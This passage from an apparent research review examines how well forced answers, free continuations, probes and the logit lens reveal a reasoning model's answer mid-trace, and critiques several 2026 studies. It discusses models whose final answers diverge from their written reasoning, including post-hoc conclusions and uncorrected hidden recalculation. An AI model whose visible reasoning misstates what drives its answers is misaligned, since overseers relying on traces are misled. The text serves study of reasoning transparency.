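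The largest category seems to depend only on answer length, which reveals little about what went wrong. In the lamp problem, a forced answer of 6 would be one character long and also a partial result. The forced answers in the paper's two worked examples, 50 and 4, also have at most two characters. Some of the 59% are therefore probably partial results too.

The first example is the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. The numbers form 50 pairs, each equal to −1, so the total is −50. All eight free continuations from the 10% prefix gave −50, while the forced answer was 50. Wang and Zhu classify this as a dropped sign, but 50 is also the number of pairs, so the forced answer may be an intermediate count.

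The forced answer was still 50 after 80% of the trace. By then the stated answer may well have been −50, which would make this a conflict case, but Wang and Zhu don't report the stated answer for this or the other failures. Most of the 208 are probably silence cases, because the cut comes so early.

The second example defines f(x) = 2ˣ and asks for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). Here f(1) = 2, f(2) = 4, f(4) = 16 and f(16) = 65,536, whose square root is 256. All eight free continuations reached 256, but the forced answer was 4. Wang and Zhu identify 4 as f(1), the result of the first step, but it is f(f(1)), the result of the second. Their broader point still holds, since 4 is a partial result.

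### Whether the prefix already held the answer

Wang and Zhu interpret the gap as evidence that the model's state contains the answer before forcing can extract it. They define recoverability more cautiously, as "not a claim about internal states", but the paper's title describes models as knowing the answer before they can say it.

Free continuations can't establish this, because the model may work out the answer after the cut. In a test on 100 MATH-500 problems, continuations from the first 10% of the trace averaged 2,276 tokens, slightly more than the 2,163 that remained in the original traces after that point.

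As a baseline without the prefix, Wang and Zhu ran Qwen3-32B eight times from the question alone and took the most common answer. This was correct for 87.6% of the solvable MATH-500 problems, compared with 89.0% with the 10% prefix. On GPQA-Diamond, the prefix added between 0.2 and 3.4 points, depending on the configuration. The model does almost as well without the first tenth of the trace, so its success when given that tenth is poor evidence that the tenth already contained the answer.

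Wang and Zhu reply that the model has a strong prior on these problems and that the prefix makes it available sooner. If so, calling an answer "recoverable" at 10% means little more than that the model can solve the problem. The longer 50% prefix did improve on the baseline, by 6.4 points on MATH-500 and by 4.7 to 8.8 points on GPQA-Diamond.

Another table in the paper gives the same baseline as 71.8% on MATH-500, which is implausible because a vote over eight full traces would then be less accurate than a single trace, at 82%. Both baseline figures could come from 359 correct answers, which is 87.6% of the 410 solvable problems and 71.8% of all 500. In that case, 87.6% is the fairer comparison with 89.0%, because both cover the same problems.

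Two further experiments also fit the idea that the model solves the problem after the cut. On a set of 50 problems, about 90% of continuations from the first 2% of the trace were correct. That is roughly 60 tokens, hardly enough to do more than restate the question and start on a plan. In the other experiment, replacing 30% of the tokens in the first 10% of a trace with random ones lowered the success rate by less than 3 percentage points. Wang and Zhu conclude that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state, but a model that ignored the damaged text and worked from the question would give the same result.

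Forced answers improved much more than free continuations as the prefix grew. In the test with 50 problems, their accuracy rose from 32% at the 2% cut to 91% at the halfway point, where free continuations scored 88%. Wang and Zhu argue that adding words to force an answer can only reduce the information a reading carries about the answer. There was no sign of a remaining loss at the halfway point, though the 3-point lead could be chance with so few problems.

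The answer could still be in the activations early in the trace. A trained head might be able to decode it, but free continuations can't show whether it is there.

Free continuations can become less accurate late in a trace. For Qwen3-32B with thinking on, the share of correct continuations on MATH-500 fell from 81% at the halfway cut to about 68% at the 90% cut. Wang and Zhu suggest that later text disturbs an answer the model could already reach. They also limit each continuation to twice the remaining length of the trace, so at the 90% cut the model has little room to check its work and may reach the limit before it answers. The limit can't fully explain the drop, because success kept rising with prefix length on GPQA-Diamond.

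### What the scores and the bound measure

Wang and Zhu score both procedures against the correct answer, so their results don't measure how often a forced answer matches the final output. Qwen3-32B with thinking on gets 18% of the problems wrong and has a forced accuracy of 34%, so its match rate could be anywhere from 16% to 52%.

The paper also connects the gap to total-variation distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. Let P_free be the distribution of answers from free continuations, P_forced the distribution after the forcing words, and a* the correct answer. Then

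P_free(a*) − P_forced(a*) ≤ d_TV(P_free, P_forced).

The inequality is correct, but the measured gap is not its left-hand side, because the forced answer comes from greedy decoding and so scores either 1 or 0 on each problem, whatever its probability.

Suppose free continuations give the correct answer with probability 0.55 and one wrong answer with probability 0.45. After the forcing words, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55, so the total-variation distance is 0.10. Greedy decoding then always picks the wrong answer, so the forced score is 0 and the measured gap is 0.55. A large measured gap can therefore come from a small shift in the probabilities, so the paper's lower bounds on the distance, such as 0.54 for Qwen3-32B at the 10% cut, don't follow from its data.

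Sampling the forced answer many times would correct this error, but the distance would still combine the effect of the forcing words with the effect of stopping the reasoning early. P_free is measured after up to thousands more tokens of reasoning and P_forced after almost none, so the distributions could differ greatly even if the forcing words did nothing except end the reasoning. Wang and Zhu predicted that the gap would shrink as the prefix grew, and it did, but it would also shrink if the missing reasoning were its only cause, because less reasoning remains after a longer prefix.

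They also ranked the five suffixes by how unusual they judged each to be, and the average gaps followed the same order. That is better evidence of a wording effect, although the ranking is subjective. The order also does not hold for Qwen3-8B with thinking off, where "Final answer:" did worse than asking for a bare number.

Wang and Zhu make a smaller error about the eight continuations. They cite Hoeffding's inequality to claim that the measured share is within 0.25 of the true probability at least 91% of the time. With eight samples, the inequality allows an error of this size with probability up to 2e⁻¹, or about 0.74, so it guarantees only 26%. The actual reliability can be much higher, such as 93% when the true probability is 0.5, if an error of exactly 0.25 counts as close enough.

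### Stopping on a confident or repeated answer

The practical result doesn't depend on the bound. When Wang and Zhu ran Qwen3-32B with thinking on and stopped it at its first non-empty forced answer, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 82% to 34%. When they used free continuations to decide when to stop and to supply the answer, accuracy stayed at 82% and the main trace was 72% shorter. The continuations can run in parallel, which saves time, but across the configurations the method used an estimated 3.6 to 5.0 times as many total tokens as one full trace.

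Other stopping methods also force an answer, usually called a trial answer in this research, but stop only when there is a sign that it is reliable. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, tested two such signs on five reasoning models and five benchmarks. They forced an answer after every step of the trace and calculated a confidence score from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. One rule stopped at the first answer with a score above 0.95, and the other stopped when three consecutive trial answers were the same.

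On average, the trial answer was wrong in 44% of the first stops based on confidence and 64% of those based on repetition. Error rates were higher on harder problems, rising from 28% on MATH-500 to 61% on AIME 2025 for confidence, and from 37% to 75% for repetition.

Some of these traces would have ended in a wrong answer anyway, so Min and colleagues compared each wrong stop with the full trace. The model went on to give a correct final output after 42% of the wrong stops triggered by confidence and 55% of those triggered by repetition. Multiplying the averages suggests that around 19% of all first stops triggered by confidence and 35% of those triggered by repetition would have replaced a correct output with a wrong one.

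A model can therefore give the same wrong forced answer several times while its reasoning is still moving towards the right one. Smoothing a series of answers removes those that disappear quickly, but a wrong answer that lasts for several steps still looks like a settled decision.

Min and colleagues tried confidence thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 and runs of one to eight matching answers with a 7-billion-parameter model on two of the harder benchmarks. No setting was both safe and efficient, and settings with fewer errors saved fewer tokens.

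They then added evidence from the text of the trace. A small model compares each step with the one before and flags steps that seem to repeat it. The system forces an answer only at flagged steps, and it normally stops after two matching answers if confidence starts above 0.98 and does not drop much. A looser rule can stop a trace that keeps repeating itself late on. Across the five models, this saved 26.2% of tokens with little change in average accuracy. With the 7-billion-parameter model, forcing an answer at every step, not just flagged ones, lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, so the state of the reasoning evidently provides information that the trial answer lacks.

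Min and colleagues also report that 41–52% of reasoning tokens come after the trial answer first matches the final output. Datta and colleagues instead use the last change in the answer. Suppose the forced answers are 12, 14, 14 and 12, with the first taken before any reasoning, and the final output is 12. The first match then comes before any reasoning, although the answer later changes twice. Counting from the first match can therefore make a decision look earlier than it was.

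### Why a forced answer departs from the text

One cause is unfinished computation. If we cut the lamp trace after its first sentence, the model may not yet have worked out the number of lamps, and a forced answer would be a guess. More reasoning before the cut should then help, whichever forcing words we use. To test this, we can let the model write another 50 or 100 tokens and force the answer again.

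The model may also have computed a partial result but not the final answer, and the forcing words make it give the partial result as its answer. That partial result would be 6 in the lamp trace, and it was 4 in the nested-function problem. Comparing the forced answer with the values in the prefix and the intermediate values of a full solution would identify many of these cases.

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) offers a possible reason why models so readily give partial results as answers. The study fixed a reasoning text in a model's context and tested which of its features determined the answer. Shuffling the sentences hardly changed accuracy, while shuffling the individual words lowered it substantially. Keeping short blocks of text intact recovered much of the loss. If the answer depends mostly on short stretches of text and not on the order of the argument,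 a model forced to answer before the argument is finished could give a number from a prominent phrase. It could also copy the last answer written in the trace for the same reason.

The wording of the suffix is another cause of differing answers. An experimenter can isolate its effect by keeping the prefix fixed and changing only the suffix, as Wang and Zhu did. If the answer changes from 14 to 7 when the experimenter requests a bare number, at least one of the two answers depends on the wording of the request.

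In a silence case, any of these can explain why a forced answer differs from the final output. A conflict case needs more care because the trace already contains a complete answer. If the lamp trace is cut off during a check after reaching 12, a forced answer of 7 may be just the number of lamps on one side, taken from that check. A forced answer of 14 is harder to dismiss, especially if it also appears with other suffixes and at neighbouring cuts.

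## What models do when the trace contains a wrong answer

If the lamp trace states 12 and the forced answer is also 12, the model may have copied the number from the trace or recalculated it from the steps. An ordinary trace rarely shows which, because its stated answer usually follows from the reasoning before it. Several researchers have therefore altered traces so that copying and recalculating give different answers.

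Garcia (2026, *The Last Word Often Wins*) gave open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters a GSM8K problem and a finished solution, then asked for the answer. Most of the solutions came from the benchmark and ended with the line "The answer is X." This amounts to forcing an answer after a trace that the model did not write.

### Removing the answer line

Garcia split each solution into thirds and corrupted one third at a time, by adding one to numbers and swapping operations such as plus and minus. With the intact solution, Qwen 2.5-3B answered 97% of problems correctly. Corrupting the first or middle third made almost no difference, but corrupting the last third cut accuracy to 21%. Researchers usually infer from such a drop that the corrupted steps were the important ones.

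But the last third also contained the answer line, so the corruption had changed the stated answer. When Garcia removed that line and kept the steps, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%. The model had apparently been taking its answer from the answer line.

The results for other models are harder to interpret, because Garcia replaced the answer line with a filler sentence. When the filler was "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of its 100 answers. A blander sentence raised its accuracy from 6% to 27%, still far below the 61% it reached with the original line. Some of that loss may come from the filler rather than the missing answer. Qwen 2.5-32B got every problem right without the answer line, even when the last third was corrupt, so it could evidently work from the rest of the solution.

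### Right and wrong reasoning, right and wrong answer lines

Garcia then combined right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong answer lines, using 300 problems per combination for Qwen 2.5-3B and 150 for Qwen3-8B.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B correct | Qwen 2.5-3B follows wrong line | Qwen3-8B correct | Qwen3-8B follows wrong line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | – | 100% | – |
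| Wrong | Right | 95% | – | 98.7% | – |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 56% | 35.3% | 64.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 95% | 4.7% | 92.0% |

Wrong reasoning hardly affected the models' accuracy when the answer line was right. They can't have been solving the problems unaided, because when they were given only the question, Qwen 2.5-3B got 6% right and Qwen3-8B got none.

Garcia puts the effect of corrupting the reasoning at 1 to 5 percentage points, but that figure applies only when the answer line is right. When the line was wrong, sound reasoning raised accuracy from 2% to 40% in the smaller model and from about 5% to 35% in the larger one. Both models used the steps to some extent but usually followed the answer line.

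Traces with correct reasoning but a wrong answer line are probably rare outside experiments. The lamp trace has both wrong reasoning, because of its miscount, and a wrong answer line. When both were wrong, the two models repeated the wrong answer more than 90% of the time.

### The conflicting answer in ten models

In a further test, Garcia kept the reasoning correct and made only the answer line wrong. Some models received a plain wrong line and others a stronger version. The paper is inconsistent about which version Qwen 2.5-3B received.

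| Model | Wrong line | Problems | Correct | Follows wrong line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Unclear | 500 | 28% | 63% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | Stronger | 200 | 0% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Stronger | 200 | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Plain | 100 | 41% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | Stronger | 500 | 2% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Plain | 100 | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | Stronger | 100 | 27% | 73% |
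| Qwen3-14B | Stronger | 200 | 52% | 48% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Plain | 100 | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | Plain | 100 | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Plain | 100 | 94% | 1% |

The 100% for Qwen 2.5-7B depends on Garcia ignoring the minus sign that the model often put before the number. Only 30% of its answers matched the wrong line exactly, although none was correct under either rule.

The fairest comparison by size is how often the Qwen 2.5 models followed the plain line, which falls from 59% at 7 billion parameters to 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. Size isn't the only influence, because Phi-4 followed the same kind of line five times as often as the Qwen model of similar size.

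At least one of the smaller models, Qwen 2.5-3B, often followed the wrong line even when it could get the answer from the steps. Garcia tested it on 200 problems. It answered 58% correctly when the solution had no answer line, and followed a stronger wrong line on 87%, so the two groups must overlap on at least 45% of the problems.

Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, doesn't seem to be the cause. The version of Qwen 2.5-7B without it followed the plain wrong line 90% of the time, and the tuned version did so 59% of the time. Position matters a great deal, since the tuned model followed the wrong answer in only 2% of cases when Garcia moved it from the end of the solution to a header above the question. In a long trace, a stated answer may therefore influence the model less once several paragraphs of checking follow it.

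These results come from one independent researcher. Nearly all the problems were school mathematics with short solutions, and the tested model had not written most of the solutions itself, so I wouldn't apply the percentages to traces of several thousand tokens with many restatements and corrections.

### Right final outputs after wrong traces

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report nearly the opposite in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They tested Qwen3-4B and three models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. For each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500, they had GPT-5 write the opening of a trace and stop immediately after an arithmetic mistake. They then put this text at the start of the tested model's trace and let the model finish the trace and write its final output.

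In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted opening adds 3 and 4 to get 6. The 32-billion-parameter model continued from there, found 10 eggs left over and concluded that Janet makes $20. After closing the trace, it added 3 and 4 correctly and gave the right answer, $18.

On GSM8K, the three R1 models gave the right final output after a wrong trace in 55–77% of runs, and corrected the mistake within the trace in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it within the trace in 42.7% of runs, and only in the final output in another 20.1%. On MATH-500, the R1 models corrected it in the final output in 41–58% of runs. For Qwen3-4B, the paper reports this rate as 10.8% in its text and 5.8% in a table.

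Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction. The correction doesn't appear in the trace, but the final output in the egg problem is a new solution with all its working. The model may have detected the mistake internally, or it may just have solved the problem again.

The team ran several controls. The table gives the share of GSM8K runs with a wrong trace and a right final output.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | R1, 8B | R1, 14B | R1, 32B |
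|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model continues the trace | 20.1% | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% |
| Trace closed right after the mistake | 80.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% |
| Question hidden | 12.1% | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Output opens "Based on my thinking above," | 12.2% | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% |
| Newly written problems | 48.7% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% |

The new problems make it unlikely that the models had memorised the answers. Hiding the question was meant to stop them from ignoring the trace and starting afresh, but in the published example the model can still rebuild the problem from the trace and solve it again. The trace repeats that Janet eats 3 eggs and uses 4 for muffins, and it subtracts from 16. Starting the output with a phrase that tied it to the trace lowered the rate for every model, by 11 to 24 points for the R1 models. The drop from 55% to 32% for the 8-billion-parameter model is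 large, though Phan and colleagues describe the reduction as slight.

A trace closed right after the mistake contains a wrong partial result but no final answer. The 14-billion-parameter model did equally well whether the trace stopped there or went on to a wrong conclusion, so the stated answer seems to have had very little effect on it.

A small verifier model checked whether each trace and each output was correct. Traces that never stated an answer could presumably fail this check too, so they may account for some of the apparent conflicts.

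### The internal evidence

Phan and colleagues also looked for signs of the correction in the models' activations. They trained a head to distinguish ordinary runs from runs that had recovered after a planted mistake, using activations averaged over the tokens of the final output. The head separated the two almost perfectly, but every recovered run also had a corrupted trace, so it might have learned to recognise the corruption rather than the correction.

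To test whether the head detects recovery or just the planted mistake, the team applied it to runs that had a planted mistake and did not recover. The head labelled 64–68% of these as recovered, compared with at least 98.6% of the runs that did recover. The team describes the lower figures as close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a head that detected only recovery should label almost none of the unrecovered runs as recovered, so much of what this one learned to detect is probably the planted mistake.

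A new head trained only on corrupted runs did distinguish those that recovered from those that didn't. On GSM8K, it ranked a recovered run above an unrecovered one 89–99% of the time. But the activations come from tokens where the recovered runs were writing correct working and the others were not. The head may be detecting a correction that is already written, which would be little evidence of whether the model's activations reflected the mistake before the output began.

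The steering experiment is more persuasive. The team took the average difference in activations between recovered and ordinary runs, which they call the critique vector, and added it while the model was writing. The logit lens maps this vector to words such as "Wait", "however" and "wrongly". Adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after planted mistakes from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to slightly above 50%. The vector therefore affects whether the model recovers, but it could do so by making the model more likely to recheck its work, which wouldn't require the model to have noticed a particular mistake.

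### Why the two results differ

The results differ most between Garcia's runs with wrong reasoning and a wrong line, where models were correct 2–5% of the time, and the R1 models, which recovered 55–77% of the time. In both cases, a faulty solution leads to a wrong stated answer.

Model size explains some of this, since copying nearly disappears in Garcia's largest model, but it can't explain the results for smaller models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed the wrong line in 98% of Garcia's runs, while the similar 8-billion-parameter model recovered in more than half of Phan's. Training to reason can't account for this difference by itself either, because DeepSeek trained both models on R1's traces. The two did start from different base models, however.

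The wording of the wrong answer also affects whether a model follows it. Qwen 2.5-7B followed the stronger line in every run and the plain one in 59% of runs. Phan's opening phrase works similarly, by instructing the model to rely on what it has just written.

I think the largest difference between the two studies is how much the model is allowed to write before it answers. From the question alone, Qwen3-8B solved none of Garcia's problems, while the smaller Qwen3-4B solved about 96% of GSM8K in Phan's ordinary runs. Most likely, Garcia's models had to answer with almost no working, so copying was the easiest way to produce a number, while Phan's models could redo the whole calculation. Nobody has tested this by comparing bare-number answers with full written answers on the same corrupted traces.

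Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing what a model does when its trace contains a wrong answer. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, they had GPT-OSS-20B add two three-digit numbers and altered the final sum in the trace. The model copied the altered number into its answer only about half the time. They infer that in the other half it had already determined the answer independently of the trace. But the trace still contained the numbers to be added and the partial sums, so the model could have recalculated the correct sum from those.

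They also altered individual steps and let the model continue from there. The model explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of the 60 continuations they labelled by hand, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In the rest, it reached the right answer without mentioning the error, either by adding a step that made the altered number fit or by giving an answer that did not follow from its written steps.

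### What agreement is worth

If a model can copy a stated answer, a matching forced answer is weak evidence that the model holds that answer, in the sense that it would give it even without the sentence stating it. We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose a model that holds the stated answer always repeats it when forced, and a model that holds a different one repeats it at the rate Garcia measured. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, agreement raises the probability that the model holds the stated answer to:

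- 61% for Qwen 2.5-3B, which copies 63% of the time
- 77% for Phi-4, which copies 30% of the time
- 99% for Qwen 2.5-32B, which copies 1% of the time

The last figure is based on a single copied answer in 100 runs, and all three assume that Garcia's rates apply to other traces. Still, the same observation can mean very little for one model and a lot for another.

The possibility of copying affects several results from earlier sections. In Adewuyi and colleagues' failed clinical runs, most forced diagnoses matched the stated ones, but the model may have copied some of them from the trace. The same problem applies to stopping rules that wait for repeated forced answers, because once the trace has stated an answer, three matching forced answers in a row may all be copies of it.

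A conflict between the written and extracted answers is more informative than a match, because the model gave a different answer despite seeing the wrong one in the text. It may still have copied that answer from elsewhere in the text. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), a study of models that grade solutions, avoids this problem in one test by replacing every occurrence of the correct value with the same wrong number, so that no correct copy remains.

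A researcher can check for copying by changing "the answer is 12" to "the answer is 15" in the lamp trace and forcing the answer again. If the model now gives 15, its earlier 12 was probably a copy. If the researcher instead deletes the sentence and the model still gives 12, the remaining steps are enough to produce that answer.

### Whether planted errors resemble a model's own

Phan and colleagues' own data give reason for caution, because wrong traces led to right final outputs far less often in their ordinary runs, with nothing planted, than after planted mistakes. When the trace was wrong in an ordinary run, the final output was right in 0% to 11% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. Across all problems, a wrong trace and a right final output occurred together at most 1.9% of the time, partly because most traces were right.

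They conclude that models don't use their critique ability on natural traces, but selection may be a simpler explanation. Planted mistakes are usually in problems the model can solve, so a second attempt often succeeds. A model's own mistakes are more likely to be in problems it finds hard, and a second attempt may fail in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), which examined 601 traces with wrong final answers, likewise found that early errors typically persisted to the end. That sample excluded traces that recovered, so it can't show how often recovery happens.

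Planting an error may also change how the model uses the trace. Kang, Musker and colleagues altered one intermediate step in their addition problems, and the model's next result followed the alteration 21.1% of the time. They then repeated the test while fixing the model's attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The rate rose to 73.3% when the pattern came from unaltered runs, and was 14.7% when it came from other altered runs. The model seems to rely less on a number that looks wrong, so an experimenter who finds that a planted error has no effect can't conclude that the original step had none.

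How natural the error looks probably matters too. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) asked models to write reasoning that ends in a given wrong answer. The models often solved the problem correctly, then added an unjustified step to reach the target. One derived 18 and arbitrarily changed it to 36. A tested model could easily notice a jump like that. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) avoids this problem by making small edits to each model's own trace, such as adding a negation or swapping a word. The edits keep the model's style but don't state the answer they imply, so this is a silence case. It tests whether a model recovers from wrong reasoning, but can't show whether the model copies a stated answer.

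Garcia tested whether it matters who wrote the reasoning. Qwen 2.5-3B wrote its own solutions to 300 problems, and Garcia added a wrong answer line to the 147 that were correct. The model gave that wrong answer 69% of the time, compared with 63% for supplied solutions, a difference that could easily be chance. Copying is evidently not limited to solutions supplied to the model, although Garcia still added the wrong answer line.

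Phan's traces have the opposite mixture: GPT-5 wrote the mistake and the tested model wrote the wrong conclusion. A fully natural test could use wrong answers that a model stated in its own traces, on problems it usually solves. Forcing the model to answer at those points, with and without room to work through the problem, would show how often it repeats its own mistake.

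## Trained heads and layer readouts

A forced answer may be copied from the trace or caused by the words used to force it. Researchers can avoid forcing by reading the model's activations while it writes as usual. Copying remains a problem because the activations also carry information about the text. A probe that returns 12 just after the lamp trace states 12 may have picked up only that statement.

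### From activations to an answer

At every token, each layer of a language model produces an activation vector h, a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe reads one such vector. For each possible answer k it has a list of weights w_k and an offset b_k, and it computes a score:

s_k = w_k · h + b_k

The probe's reading is the answer with the highest score. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(s_k) / Σⱼ exp(s_j). To train the probe, researchers collect activations from many traces, label each one with an answer, and adjust the probe's weights, but not the language model's, until the probabilities fit the labels. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, trained a separate probe of this kind for each token position and layer in short arithmetic traces.

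One token may not carry enough information, so other probes pool the activations of many tokens. For tokens 1 to n, a typical pooled probe computes

aᵢ = exp(q · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)

z = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ

p = softmax(Wz + b)

The learned vector q gives a large weight aᵢ to tokens whose activations help to predict the label. The vector z is the weighted average of the activations, and the last line applies a linear probe to it. Boppana and colleagues use a probe of this kind. Pooling helps the probe find an answer that the model computed several sentences earlier, but it also helps the probe find the place where the trace states one.

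The logit lens needs no training. A language model normally multiplies its last activation vector by an output matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same with the vector from an earlier layer ℓ:

p_ℓ(w) = softmax(U · norm(h_ℓ))_w

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output matrix, and w is the token of interest. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's prediction of the next token. The lens therefore reads candidates for the next token, and may miss an answer that the model has computed but is not about to write. If the model splits numbers into digits, the first token also can't distinguish 14 from 12.

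### What the training labels determine

Nobody has labels for the answer a model holds at a given token, so researchers train heads on something they can observe, usually the final output or whether an answer is correct. A head trained on final outputs learns to predict the answer the model will eventually give, and one trained on correctness learns to estimate whether an answer is right.

Suppose a different lamp trace begins "Each side has 7 lamps, so the answer is 14. Let me check by dividing 60 by 10." The check gives 6, and the model changes its final output to 12. We cut the trace just before the model does the division. If many of the training traces with this kind of check ended in 12, a head trained on final outputs might put 70% on 12. That would correctly predict the final output, even though the stated answer of 14 is correct. This is a conflict case, but the head has predicted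 a mistake that the model hasn't made yet. The model need not have held 12 at the cut, and might well give 14 if forced to answer there.

A head trained on correctness might give the 14 in the same prefix a 90% chance of being right. A 10% chance would suggest that the 14 is wrong without indicating another answer, so it would count as a conflict case only if the question had just two options.

The labels can also come from a language model. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States* trains a head to grade reasoning steps, using labels from either a larger model or the model under study. The head learns to reproduce the labelling model's judgements, including its errors. Training on forced answers would better reflect the model's answer at that point in the reasoning, but the head would also learn any effects of forcing.

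### Grading the answers in a trace

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained heads to grade the answers that appear within a trace. They used QwQ-32B and five models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, a multiple-choice logic test.

Their software split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever it found a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". A reader model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the answer from each chunk that had one and compared it with the correct answer. The software then merged each chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. On MATH, this gave six or seven graded answers per trace for the 8-billion-parameter model.

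For each chunk, the head reads the last-layer activation vector e at the final token and computes the probability that the chunk's answer is correct:

p = σ(ReLU(eW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. In many cases a linear version did about as well, and the selection procedure chose it because it was smaller.

Zhang and colleagues report AUC, the chance that a head scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. They state that every head reached at least 0.7 on new problems from the dataset it was trained on, but their transfer results include one at 0.67. They also state that the calibration error, the average gap between a predicted probability and the observed success rate, is below 0.1. That holds for 18 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and the highest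 value is 0.14.

The heads transferred well between similar kinds of problem. The table gives AUC for the 8-billion-parameter model, with the calibration error in brackets.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

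On AIME, a head could rank answers fairly well and still give badly wrong probabilities. A rule that stops the trace when the probability exceeds a fixed value would then stop at the wrong times. The AIME results are also uncertain because the test set had only 30 problems.

Part of the AUC may come from recognising hard problems. If every answer to an easy problem is right and every answer to a hard one is wrong, a head can score well by judging only the problem's difficulty. A second experiment suggests that the heads do more than this. Zhang and colleagues trained a head on activations from earlier paragraphs in each chunk to predict whether the next answer would be correct. Accuracy rose from about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk to 79% at the end, although the problem stayed the same.

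Even an accuracy of 79% is only slightly better than always predicting "right", which would score about 77% because that share of the answers in the dataset were right. AUC is the better measure here because training gave extra weight to the rarer wrong answers, which can lower accuracy.

The labels in this second experiment can also produce the same kind of gap as in the lamp trace. After a correct answer, a new chunk might open with "Wait, let me double-check". If the next answer is wrong, that opening paragraph is labeled "wrong" even though the most recent stated answer is right. A low score there would suggest that the next answer will be wrong.

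In an early-stopping test on MATH, the 8-billion-parameter model stopped at the first answer the head scored above 0.85. It got 88.2% of problems right, compared with 88.6% for full traces, and generated about 24% fewer tokens. Raising the threshold to 0.9 matched the accuracy of full traces and saved 19% of tokens. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was about 82.5% accurate, compared with 87.4% for a head with a threshold of 0.8 and a similar number of tokens.

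Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but fail to use this information efficiently. The early-stopping result supports the practical part of the claim. But the head learned from thousands of outside labels, so its success doesn't show that the model has a comparable judgement of its own to act on.

### Answers decoded before the trace begins

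*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* applies a probe before the model has written any reasoning, so every answer the probe returns is a silence case. The study covered five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four tasks with two possible answers each. The models had to spot anachronisms, judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, judge whether social behaviour is acceptable, and decide whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

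The probe reads the activation at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". The researchers averaged these activations over training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

The score for a new question is the cosine similarity between its activation and w. The labels came from the final output, so this head predicts that output. The table shows the published results averaged over the five models.

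| Task | Accuracy gain from reasoning | AUC before the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Social behaviour | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Sport | 9.4 points | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.748 |

The head's success on anachronisms can't come only from tracking the correct answer. Qwen 2.5-1.5B got a third of those questions wrong after reasoning, yet the head predicted its final answers with an AUC of 0.988.

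On the same task, Qwen 2.5-7B was 75% accurate when it had to answer at once and 87% accurate after reasoning, so at least 12% of its answers must have differed between the two conditions. The head predicted the answers given after reasoning with an AUC of 1.000, so it evidently forecast many answers that differed from the model's current answer, the one it gave when asked directly. The prompts also differed slightly, which may explain some of the changes.

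To test whether w affects the answer, the researchers added a multiple of w to the activations at every token the model wrote. They chose questions the model had answered correctly and pushed towards the opposite answer. As a control, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. For every model and task, pushing along w changed more answers than the control did. The control had an effect too, and at high strength it generally changed about half of the answers, as random guessing would.

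In one example, a model first judges a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi correctly. After a push towards "yes", it writes in its trace that he is a basketball player, and its final answer changes. In other runs where the answer changed, the model stated true premises in its trace and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

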